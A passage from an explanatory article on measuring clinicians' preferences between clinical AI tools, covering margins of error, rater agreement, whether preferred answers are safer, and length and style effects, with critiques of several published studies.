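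DoxGPT's and OpenEvidence's scores can't be meaningfully compared, even though they are close. DoxGPT's win difference among physicians is about +22, counting every choice of another tool as a loss, and OpenEvidence's is +24.7 for accuracy in the Real-POCQi comparison. The two products were tested against different rivals and on different questions, and Doximity's participants had to name a winner even when they found the answers nearly the same.

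OpenEvidence and Doximity both had strong commercial reasons to publicise favourable results. They were suing each other until they settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). In July 2026, a Stanford-led team tested both companies' tools for harmful errors and found no statistically significant difference among the four clinical tools it reached by API. According to Palmer, Doximity nevertheless publicised that it had ranked above OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence publicised a separate part of the study, in which doctors could use any tool they liked and none chose Doximity's.

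### Does knowing a product change the verdict?

OpenEvidence did better on accuracy among physicians who had an account with it than among those who didn't, even with the names hidden, perhaps because some account holders recognised its style. Its win differences on the other four dimensions also show a gap between the two groups.

| Dimension | With an account | Without an account | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
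| Accuracy | +33.8 | +22.6 | 11.2 |
| Clinical usefulness | +41.2 | +28.7 | 12.5 |
| Source quality | +46.7 | +44.3 | 2.4 |
| Ease of verification | +40.6 | +33.7 | 6.9 |
| Completeness | +44.3 | +30.6 | 13.7 |

Loyalty among account holders can't explain OpenEvidence's lead among clinicians without an account. The gaps between the two groups are also uncertain. For accuracy, the 95% intervals are +27.3 to +40.4 with an account and +15.4 to +29.7 without, so they overlap slightly.

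A gap also doesn't prove that account holders recognised the answers. Doctors chose whether to open an account, and those who like OpenEvidence's way of answering were presumably more likely to do so. They might prefer its answers even without knowing the source. If the higher scores reflect taste rather than brand loyalty, they may be the more relevant ones for a hospital whose doctors already use OpenEvidence.

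*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) compared physicians' ratings with and without blinding. Physicians first used GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence to answer 25 clinical dilemmas and rated the responses, knowing which system they were using. In a later, blinded stage, they rated responses from either a language model or a person working alone. Across 100 responses in total, the median ratings in the two stages were similar (p = 0.90).

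This is weak evidence about the effect of a brand, because the responses changed along with the labels. If a familiar name raised the ratings in the first stage, and the human responses were better in the second, the two effects could cancel out. A median on a five-point scale can also hide modest differences, and a high p-value doesn't mean that two sets of ratings are equal. The comparison combines the three AI systems, so it can't show whether one vendor's name helps more than another's.

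To test whether vendors' names affect clinicians' picks, researchers could show all the clinicians the same pairs of answers and tell a randomly chosen half of the clinicians which vendor produced each answer. Any difference in win rates between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, would be the effect of the names.

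## How far do clinicians agree, and how certain is a score?

A net preference score of +20 from 300 independent appearances has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. If only three clinicians made all the picks, the margin could be more than three times as wide. Clinicians also disagree about many individual outputs. Averaging their picks cancels out random disagreement, but it also hides disagreement between clinicians who want different things from an answer.

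### The margin of error

Count each appearance as +1 for a best pick, -1 for a worst pick and 0 otherwise, and call the shares of best and worst picks *b* and *w*. The results average *b* − *w*, which is the score, and their squares average *b* + *w*. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and averaging *n* independent appearances divides it by *n*:

variance of the score = (*b* + *w* − (*b* − *w*)²) ÷ *n*

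*Interval Estimation for the 'Net Promoter Score'* (Rocks, 2016) gives the same formula for that score, which is also an average of +1s, 0s and -1s.

Suppose clinicians pick a system as best in 40% of 300 appearances and as worst in 20%, for a net score of +20. The formula's numerator is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.043, or 4.3 points. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about +11.5 to +28.5. Halving that margin would require four times as many appearances, and reducing it to 5 points would require about 860 in total.

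Two systems with similar scores can have different margins of error. In the earlier example with 100 cases, system B had 30 best and 35 worst picks, while system C had 20 of each. B's margin is about 16 points and C's is about 12, because clinicians picked B's answers as best or worst more often. Readers can't calculate the margin from the score alone, which is another reason to publish both shares.

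The number *n* counts comparison sets, not pairs. A set of four can give a system three pairwise results, but treating 300 sets as 900 independent comparisons would make the interval far too narrow.

The formula is also unreliable in small samples. Rocks simulated surveys based on real companies' results and found that a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 91% of the time with 15 respondents, and 82% with five. If clinicians pick a system as best in all ten of its appearances, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. One correction Rocks tested adds three imaginary responses before the calculation. For best-worst picks, this adds 0.75 to the best count, 0.75 to the worst count and 1.5 to the "neither" count. The system with ten best picks then gets an interval from about +48 to +100.

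### Why the number of clinicians matters

A neurologist who likes short answers will tend to favour the same system again and again, so her twentieth pick reveals less than a first pick by someone else. Suppose each clinician judges *m* cases, and *r* is the correlation between a system's results in any two of them. The variance of a clinician's total contains *m* individual variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *r* times the size of a variance. Dividing by *m* variances, which is what independent judgements would give, leaves the *design effect*:

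design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The variance is multiplied by this factor and the margin of error by its square root. Here is the effect on the score of +20 if *r* is 0.1.

| Clinicians | Cases each | Design effect | Equivalent independent appearances | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 | ±8.5 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.1 | 273 | ±8.9 |
| 15 | 20 | 2.9 | 103 | ±14.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 10.9 | 28 | ±28.0 |

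With three clinicians, a score of +20 is compatible with no preference. The real uncertainty is greater, because three people are too few to show how much clinicians differ from one another.

An organiser can estimate the design effect from the results by comparing the spread of clinicians' scores with the spread expected from chance. If each clinician judged 20 cases, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 16.7 points, using the shares in this example. If the observed standard deviation is 30 points, the design effect is (30/16.7)², or about 3.2.

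Repeated judgments of one case cause the same problem. If ten clinicians judge the same four answers about the seizure patient, most of them may reject the one that recommends starting a drug without a scan. Their picks are good evidence about that case but little evidence about how the system handles others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this kind of clustering in computer-marked tests. One test has the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, but allowing for the repeated questions raised it to 1.62. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for clustering tripled the standard error.

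More judgements per case still help, up to a point. In Miller's example, a model answers each question several times, and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. A second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, but even unlimited answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. The same reasoning applies to asking more clinicians about each case. With a fixed number of judgements, an organiser gains more precision by adding cases than by adding clinicians per case, although measuring agreement requires at least two clinicians on some cases.

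### Resampling clinicians and cases

The design effect is simple to calculate when every clinician judges the same number of cases. Real evaluations are less regular, and they usually include several judgments from each clinician and several of each case. A *bootstrap* handles this by drawing many new samples from the existing results and measuring how much the score varies between them.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a bootstrap for data with two overlapping kinds of repetition, such as ratings from customers who each rate many films. For clinical comparisons, the analyst puts the picks in a grid with a row for each clinician and a column for each case. She draws the original number of clinicians at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. She then draws cases in the same way and keeps the picks where the chosen rows and columns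 meet. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example in which one participant is drawn twice and one item three times, so their shared result counts six times. The analyst recalculates the scores for each sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of each score's values as its interval. Each best pick has to stay with its matching worst pick so that every sample has equal numbers of both.

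Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for data of this kind. Owen shows that resampling both rows and columns errs towards overestimating the variance. The error is small when clinicians and cases each have many judgements and their effects are large. When most of the variation belongs to individual judgements, the method can triple the variance, which makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide as it should be. Subtracting twice the variance estimated by an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single judgements, removes the excess.

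*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* resampled questions for its main intervals and physicians as a check, but never both together. This hardly matters for OpenEvidence, because both methods gave almost the same interval around its accuracy score of +24.7. If OpenEvidence won 41% of about 500 plain-text comparisons and lost 16.5%, the simple formula for independent comparisons also gives a margin of about 6 points. Clustering therefore added little uncertainty, probably because each physician judged only about eight questions and most questions had only one or two verdicts. Even if the true variance were three times as large, the margin would be about 11 points and OpenEvidence's lead would still be clear.

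In the check, however, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy score fell from -1.5 to -7.5, and its interval no longer included zero. Resampling physicians instead of questions should change the interval but not the score. The four systems' scores in the check also add up to about -10 instead of zero. The most likely explanation is that the check left out the reweighting that gives every pairing equal importance, so Claude's more frequent comparisons with OpenEvidence lowered its score.

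### How often physicians agreed in the Real-POCQi comparison

Feng's team also compared physicians who had judged the same two answers to the same question in the same display. They agreed 74.1% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the dimension. Yet weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on ease of verification.

The raw agreement figures look high partly because two verdicts count as agreeing if they are no more than one step apart on the five-step scale. A physician who chose "about equal" therefore counts as agreeing with one who chose "A is somewhat better", although the first verdict is a tie and the second is a win for A. If physicians chose among the five options at random with equal probability, they would agree 52% of the time, because 13 of the 25 possible combinations count as agreement.

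Chance agreement is even higher when verdicts cluster in the middle. Suppose 40% of verdicts are "about equal", 25% are "somewhat better" in each direction and 5% are "much better" in each direction. Two physicians picking verdicts at random in these proportions would agree to within one step 74% of the time. The 40% is close to the real share of ties on accuracy, but the split between "somewhat" and "much" is invented. The example shows that 75% agreement could be barely above chance.

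Weighted kappa is a stricter measure of agreement. It squares the distance, in steps, between two physicians' verdicts and compares the average with what randomly pairing the same verdicts would give. A kappa of 0.38 means that the average squared distance was 38% smaller than expected by chance. For ease of verification, it was only 9% smaller. Most of the physicians had to judge that dimension without seeing any citations, so they may have had to guess what the question meant.

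Kappa can also understate agreement when most verdicts are alike. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all of those shared verdicts were "yes", but 0.77 when "yes" and "no" were about equally common. The many near-ties in the Real-POCQi comparison may have lowered its kappas in a similar way.

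Even so, the paper's description of the four higher kappas as "moderate to high" is too favourable. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* sets out a widely used scale on which 0.09 is "slight", values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", and "moderate" starts at 0.41. That study describes the categories as arbitrary, but a reader who sees "moderate to high" will expect more than 0.23.

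The kappas are also uncertain. Each question received an average of 1.9 verdicts, spread over six pairings of systems and two displays. By a rough calculation, only about 100 pairs of verdicts were on the same question, pairing and display, so the differences among the four higher kappas may be due to chance.

This is consistent with the narrow interval around OpenEvidence's score, because kappa describes how well one physician's verdict predicts another's on a single pair of answers, whereas the score averages about 500 comparisons. A hospital can be fairly sure that physicians like these would prefer OpenEvidence overall and still be unable to predict what any one of them will think of a particular answer.

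### Psychiatrists who disagreed on principle

More judgements make an average more precise, but they don't establish what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

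Their agreement was poor on every factor. In the table, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, and a value of zero means agreement is no better than chance.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean from A | Mean from B | Mean from C |
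|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | -0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | -0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | -0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | -0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
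| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. B worried about a safe response "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". C cared most about the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, C gave high marks for boundaries only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Another training session wouldn't have removed that disagreement, because A and C both understood the scale and had defensible reasons for their marks.

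Some of the paper's interpretations go too far. The alpha for boundaries is negative because C's marks were so much lower overall. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low, but the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists tended, very weakly, to put the responses in the same order. They also say that C saw the most potential for harm, citing C's high ratings on the two harm factors, but 5 means no harm in the rubric in the paper's appendix. If the psychiatrists used that rubric, C rated the responses as safer than the others did, and as worse at explaining their limits.

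In the detailed results, the three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations, though only slightly more than about those on suicidal thoughts. Ratings were an average of 0.602 points from the psychiatrists' mean for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD. The abstract reports that disagreement was greatest over suicide and self-harm, but the results still support the broader claim that experts disagreed more about dangerous situations.

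The psychiatrists rated each response on its own, so differences in strictness count as disagreement. Best-worst picks would remove those differences. All four models apparently answered the same 90 messages, so the researchers could check how much disagreement would remain. For each message, they could treat each psychiatrist's highest- and lowest-rated responses as best and worst picks and see whether the three psychiatrists' picks match.

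Differences of principle would remain after that change. Suppose system X always reminds users that it is an AI, while system Y leaves out the reminder and sounds warmer. Psychiatrists who think like C always choose X, and those who think like B always choose Y. X scores +20 if the organiser recruits 60 of the first kind and 40 of the second, -20 if those numbers are reversed, and zero if the split is equal. Recruiting thousands more psychiatrists in the same proportions would narrow the interval without revealing that the score depends on the mix of psychiatrists recruited.

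Averaging more experts would also make the ratings look much more reliable. Across all factors, the ICC was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three. Averaging about 25 psychiatrists would raise it to 0.90, by the standard formula for averaging raters. That average would be a stable measure of what the group thinks, but it might not match any individual psychiatrist's idea of a good response.

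### Radiologists and oncologists choose different summaries

In radiology, clinicians' preferences differed by job. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used 200 CT reports from a cancer centre in Florida. Each case had three versions of the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a radiologist's report: the radiologist's original, one from a custom model by the company Rad AI, and one from GPT-4.1, the generic model. Clinicians chose the version they preferred without knowing the sources.

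Each clinician chose one of three, so the shares add up to 100%, and readers can calculate them from the differences the paper reports.

| Raters | Ratings | Original | Custom | Generic | Custom minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 radiologists who wrote the originals | 200 | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% | +39.5 |
| 3 independent radiologists | 240 | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% | +30.0 |
| 3 oncologists | 240 | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% | +2.1 |

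A result can depend a lot on who is judging. The authoring radiologists chose the custom model far more often than the generic one, while the oncologists chose the two almost equally often. These results aren't net preference scores, because nobody picked a worst version.

Length is a likely reason. The generic model's impressions averaged 75 words and the custom model's 34. Authoring radiologists rated the generic versions 1.30 out of 3 for conciseness and the custom ones 2.84. The oncologists, who have to act on these reports, found the generic versions slightly clearer, though no more useful. Rad AI, which employs some of the researchers, had also trained the custom model on two to five years of the authoring radiologists' own reports, so it had learned to write as they do. Their preference for it is therefore weak evidence of how radiologists elsewhere would choose. The independent radiologists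 also preferred it to the generic model, which suggests that familiarity isn't the only reason.

The paper's significance tests wrongly treat the shares as if they came from separate groups of clinicians, when a vote for one version is a vote that the others can't get. The correct variance for the difference between two shares has the same form as the variance of a net preference score, with the two shares in place of *b* and *w*. The authoring radiologists preferred their own impressions to the custom model's by 52.5% to 43.5%. With the correct variance, the standard error of that difference rises from 5.0 to 6.9 points and the p-value from 0.07 to about 0.19. The 39.5-point gap still clearly differs from zero, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The oncologists' 2.1-point gap has a margin of about 11, so they may have had a modest preference in either direction.

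It is also a mistake to compare two net preference scores from the same sets as if they were independent. Miller recommends analysing differences question by question, which usually narrows the interval on ordinary tests because models tend to do badly on the same questions. With best-worst picks, the interval tends to widen instead, because when one system is picked as best, its rivals in that set cannot be. With four equally variable systems, the true standard error of the difference between two scores is typically about 15% larger than it would be if the scores were independent.

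Correcting the test doesn't solve the problem of having so few raters. Each oncologist judged 80 cases and each authoring radiologist 50. The two groups' scores, 39.5 and 2.1, differ by about 37 points. If *r* were 0.1 within each clinician's choices, the margin of error on that difference would also be about 37 points. The difference is plausible and fits the groups' comments on length, but seven clinicians are too few to show that oncologists and radiologists differ in general.

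Agreement within the groups was low as well. On 40 cases that two raters from the same group judged, alpha for the preferred version was 0.29 among oncologists and 0.03 among independent radiologists. Alpha corrects for how often a group chooses each version, so the independent radiologists' clear dislike of the generic version adds little to it. They mostly rejected that version and then split over the other two. The oncologists showed no overall preference, but they agreed somewhat about which version was better in a given case. Both alphas have wide intervals, so the difference between the groups may not be real.

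### Noise to average out, or differences to report?

Disagreement between clinicians can be read as noise or as information about what different clinicians need. A tired clinician might miss an omission, or pick at random between two good answers, and choose differently tomorrow. If disagreement is noise of this kind, adding clinicians and cases solves the problem, and a single score with a proper interval is a fair summary. If it reflects different needs, an organiser should report each group separately, because a pooled score depends on how many clinicians from each group were recruited. In the radiology study, for example, pooling all 680 choices puts the custom model 23 points ahead of the generic one, a gap that matches neither the radiologists' result nor the oncologists'.

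*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the largest analysis of physicians' disagreement about AI answers, examined 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, and could include both real differences of opinion about particular answers and random inconsistency. The analysis can't fully separate these two. Repeat judgements of the same case by the same physician would have helped, but there were none.

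That 2.4% doesn't mean physicians have similar tastes, because one who values brevity and one who values detail could approve the same number of answers overall but choose different ones. The physicians also judged against stated criteria, which leaves less room for taste than an open choice between answers.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain. An organiser could therefore reduce disagreement by adding missing details, such as whether the seizure patient's hospital has an MRI scanner. The reduction would be limited, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

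An organiser can find out which view fits a particular evaluation by showing some clinicians the same comparison set again a few weeks later, with the answers in a new order. If they often reverse their own picks, much of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their picks but differ from one another, the differences are real, and the organiser can check whether they follow specialty, experience or the output's intended use. Nagar and colleagues found that orthopaedic surgeons strongly preferred the team's model to GPT-5, while family physicians didn't. If no obvious grouping explains the differences, the organiser can still publish the spread of individual clinicians' scores. Neither repeating the comparisons nor looking for groupings can show whether a shared preference is medically correct.

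## Do clinicians prefer the more accurate and safer answer?

Clinicians usually prefer the more accurate and safer answer when they notice a difference. In the largest study of the question, clinicians compared pairs of answers and also scored each answer for safety. When the two safety scores differed, the clinician had chosen the answer they scored as safer about 93% of the time. But a high net preference score doesn't show that a system is safe, because clinicians may miss an error, or all the answers in a set may share it.

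### Identical scores from safe and unsafe answers

Suppose a neurologist judges four answers about the seizure patient, all of which recommend an MRI and an EEG. Answer A is the clearest, B and C are a little wordy, and D gives its advice only after a page of background, so she picks A as best and D as worst. A colleague judges four other answers, all of which recommend starting an anti-seizure drug without a scan. They differ in clarity in the same way, so he also picks A as best and D as worst.

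If this happened in 100 cases, A would score +100 and D -100 in both evaluations, even though every answer in the first was safe and every answer in the second could have harmed a patient. An organiser could distinguish the two evaluations by asking each clinician whether she would act on the best answer and whether the worst could cause harm.

The score also changes little when a system is dangerous only occasionally, because a worst pick counts the same whether the answer was dangerous or merely dull. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice in 5% of cases, and clinicians always notice the danger and pick those answers as worst. If they would otherwise have picked those answers as neither best nor worst, the score falls by five points. A hospital would want to know that one answer in 20 was dangerous, but the drop is smaller than the margin of error, which is 8.5 points for a score of +20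 from 300 independent appearances.

### Preference and failure rates in the MOOVE study

Elhassan and colleagues had both kinds of judgement from the MOOVE platform, where clinicians choose between two unnamed answers and also score answers on separate criteria. Scores run from -2, for a dangerous or seriously misleading answer, to +2, for a strong one. The researchers counted a score of -1 or below as a failure and focused on harmlessness and accuracy.

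The data, published in August 2026, include 26,804 preferences and more than 376,000 ratings from over 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians judged answers from 13 AI models to 9,236 prompts in 76 specialties. The main table covers 12 of these models and gives preference strength estimated with a Bradley-Terry model.

| Model | Preference strength | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on ECG images |
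|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | -0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
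| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | -0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | -0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Elhassan and colleagues call "a more conservative model", came second in preference and failed 7.2% of the time. The gap between their strengths implies that GPT-OSS would win only about 52% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so clinicians' preferences barely separated two models with very different failure rates.

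### Recalculating the correlation

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their main chart plots the models' preference ranks against harmlessness failures and gives a correlation of -0.61, or -0.64 if calculated from ranks. But the preference strengths and failure rates in the table above give about -0.06 by either method. The chart's correlations are roughly ten times as large, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point.

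The correction helps the paper's argument. A correlation of -0.61 between preference strength and failures would mean that the preferred models tended to fail less often, but at -0.06, preference was almost no guide to the failure rate. With only 12 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.6 to +0.5.

A more serious problem is that the models faced different tasks. All five models that clinicians tested on ECG images failed on accuracy more often than any of the seven they didn't. In the cardiology ECG category, 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy. GPT-4o might have done much better if it had answered only text questions, as DeepSeek-Chat did. Llama 3.3 70B's perfect accuracy record is probably based on few ratings, since the confidence interval for its average accuracy extends to 2.32 on a scale that stops at 2.

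This mixture of tasks could produce a correlation near zero even if every clinician always chose the safer answer, because clinicians compare answers to the same case, while a failure rate also depends on how hard the cases are. Suppose system P reads only ECGs and gets half of them wrong, but competing systems get even more wrong, so clinicians usually prefer P. System Q answers only simple questions about drug doses and fails on 2% of them, but competing systems fail on 1%, so Q loses slightly more often than it wins. P then has a higher preference score than Q, even though its failure rate is 25 times as high.

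Without the five models tested on images, the rank correlation among the other seven is about +0.2, so the preferred models failed slightly more often. Seven models are too few to establish that pattern, and they may not all have answered the same text questions.

Some of the study's other figures are inconsistent. Its breakdown by case length gives harmlessness failure rates of 22.0% for shorter cases and 36.9% for longer ones, but no model in the main table fails more than 18.0% of the time. The two analyses probably use different data or definitions, since the missing thirteenth model could explain the gap only if it failed very often and supplied a large share of the answers. The text also describes some of the most preferred models as having negative average scores, but the only negative average in the table is for the accuracy of Qwen-VL Max, which ranks ninth.

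A buyer couldn't have used this preference ranking to find the model with the fewest failures. A single failure rate wouldn't have been enough either, because clinicians found a failure on harmlessness or accuracy in 0.5% of endocrinology answers and 38.2% of pathology answers.

### When clinicians score the two answers they compare

Comparing two answers to the same case avoids the problem of comparing across different tasks. For 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, Elhassan and colleagues had the clinician's choice, her scores for both answers, and the other data they needed. They report how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one, and how often it scored no higher. The other columns can be calculated from those two figures.

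| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Same score | Chosen answer scored higher | Chose the higher-scoring answer when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 97% |
| Managing uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no safer than the other in 46.0% of comparisons. In most of these, the two answers had the same harmlessness score, perhaps often because both were safe. A clinician choosing between two harmless answers has to use some other criterion. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any available criterion. The last column is better evidence of whether clinicians sacrifice safety for other qualities, and it suggests that they rarely do so knowingly.

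The scores can show at most whether a clinician knowingly chose a less accurate or less safe answer, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the scores. If she overlooked a wrong dose, neither her choice nor her scores would reflect it. She may also have given higher scores to the answer she already liked. A stricter test would have other clinicians, or a pharmacist with a reference book, check the answers without knowing which one she chose.

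In Palm and colleagues' study, preference and accuracy may have diverged. Evaluators preferred the AI scribe's notes overall, but found hallucinations in 31% of them, compared with 20% of the physicians' notes. They also rated the AI's notes slightly lower for accuracy (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.13). The evaluators may have cared more about the thoroughness of the AI's notes than about the hallucinations in them.

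That doesn't mean the evaluators accepted dangerous errors, because they recorded whether a note contained a hallucination but not how serious it was. An invented detail about a patient's holiday matters less than an invented allergy. The published totals also don't show how often an evaluator chose a note with a hallucination over one without. The preference wasn't universal either, as both obstetrics and gynaecology evaluators preferred the physician's notes, by 88% to 6% and 65% to 29%, while both cardiology evaluators preferred the AI's.

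### How much of a preference is about safety?

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to measure what drives clinicians' choices. They predicted each choice from differences between the two answers, using one group of features at a time. The safety group contained the clinician's scores for accuracy and harmlessness. The "surface" group contained the answer's length and, where available, the clinician's scores for clarity and completeness. A third group covered whether an answer refused to help or told the user to seek more urgent care.

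A pseudo-R² measures the quality of each prediction, from 0 if the features don't help to 1 if they predict every choice perfectly.

| Features used | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Safety | 0.551 |
| Surface | 0.588 |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 |
| All features | 0.731 |

The study's headline split, 48.3% of explained preference for safety and 51.7% for surface features, comes from dividing each group's figure by the sum of the two. It doesn't show that clinicians chose on style slightly more than half the time, because the two groups must overlap a great deal. Their figures add up to 1.139, far more than the 0.731 that all the features achieve together.

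The overlap can be estimated from the same figures. Adding the safety scores to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by 0.143, and adding the surface features to the safety scores raises it by 0.180. The remaining 0.408, more than half the total, could be attributed to either group. Clinicians tended to rate the same answers as safe, clear and complete, so it isn't possible to tell from this analysis which of those qualities they were responding to.

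"Surface" is also a misleading label for completeness. If an answer about the seizure patient leaves out the EEG, a clinician might mark it down for completeness, but the omission is a medical fault. Length and clarity are closer to the usual meaning of "surface", but the study doesn't report their contribution separately.

### Should a safety score overrule a preference?

Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking, which reverses a clinician's vote for answer A over B if the clinician scored B higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They then refit the Bradley-Terry model. In the comparisons with complete data, this would reverse between 4.0% and 6.1% of the votes, depending on how many votes contradict both scores.

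A few reversals can change the order of closely ranked models. If 5 of a system's 100 comparisons change from wins to losses, its win difference falls by 10 points. The adjustment in the study did change the order of the models, but the new order isn't necessarily safer, because the models still faced different tasks.

The rule can also give the win to the worse answer. Suppose A scores +1 for harmlessness and +2 for accuracy, while B scores +2 for harmlessness and -1 for accuracy. The clinician sensibly prefers A, but the rule gives B the win because its harmlessness score is higher. If both answers score -2 on both criteria, the clinician's vote stands, so a dangerous answer still wins.

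Zhao and colleagues use a simpler rule in their rubric-based benchmark, where any safety-critical error reduces an answer's score to zero. An organiser could do something similar by leaving the preferences unchanged and publishing each system's rate of dangerous answers next to its score. A buyer could then reject any system above a chosen rate before looking at preferences. This would keep the two measures separate, whereas reversing votes combines them into a number that measures neither.

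### Do clinicians simply prefer longer answers?

Longer answers did better in the Real-POCQi comparison, even when physicians were judging accuracy. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* splits each system's win differences by whether its answer was longer or shorter than the other system's.

| System | Accuracy when longer | Accuracy when shorter | Completeness when longer | Completeness when shorter |
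|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | -25.5 | +18.4 | -37.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | -20.9 | +16.1 | -39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | -23.2 | +29.2 | -41.4 |

This pattern hurt GPT-5.5's score most, because its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. If its answer had been the longer one half the time, and its scores for longer and shorter answers had stayed the same, its overall accuracy score would have been about -11 instead of -21. This is a rough estimate. GPT-5.5 rarely gave the longer answer, so its score of +2.1 when it did has an interval from -13.7 to +19.1, and those questions may have been unusual.

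Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead. Its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and its scores were positive even when its answer was shorter.

The systems scored 25 to 43 points higher on source quality when their answers were longer, compared with 19 to 32 points higher on accuracy. These figures don't support the paper's description of source quality as the dimension least sensitive to length. An answer doesn't gain more authoritative sources just by being longer. Longer answers may have named more guidelines and trials, or this may be another instance of the halo effect.

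On MedArena, the median preferred answer had 4,386 characters and the median rejected answer had 3,804, a difference of about 15%. Wu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of style from the rest by adding five features to the Bradley-Terry model. In the extended model, the log of the odds that A beats B is

*u*(A) − *u*(B) + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*₅*x*₅

where each *x* measures how much more of a feature A has than B, and each *β* is the effect of that feature on clinicians' choices.

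| Feature | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | -0.399 | -0.751 to -0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | -0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | -0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | -0.057 to 0.219 |

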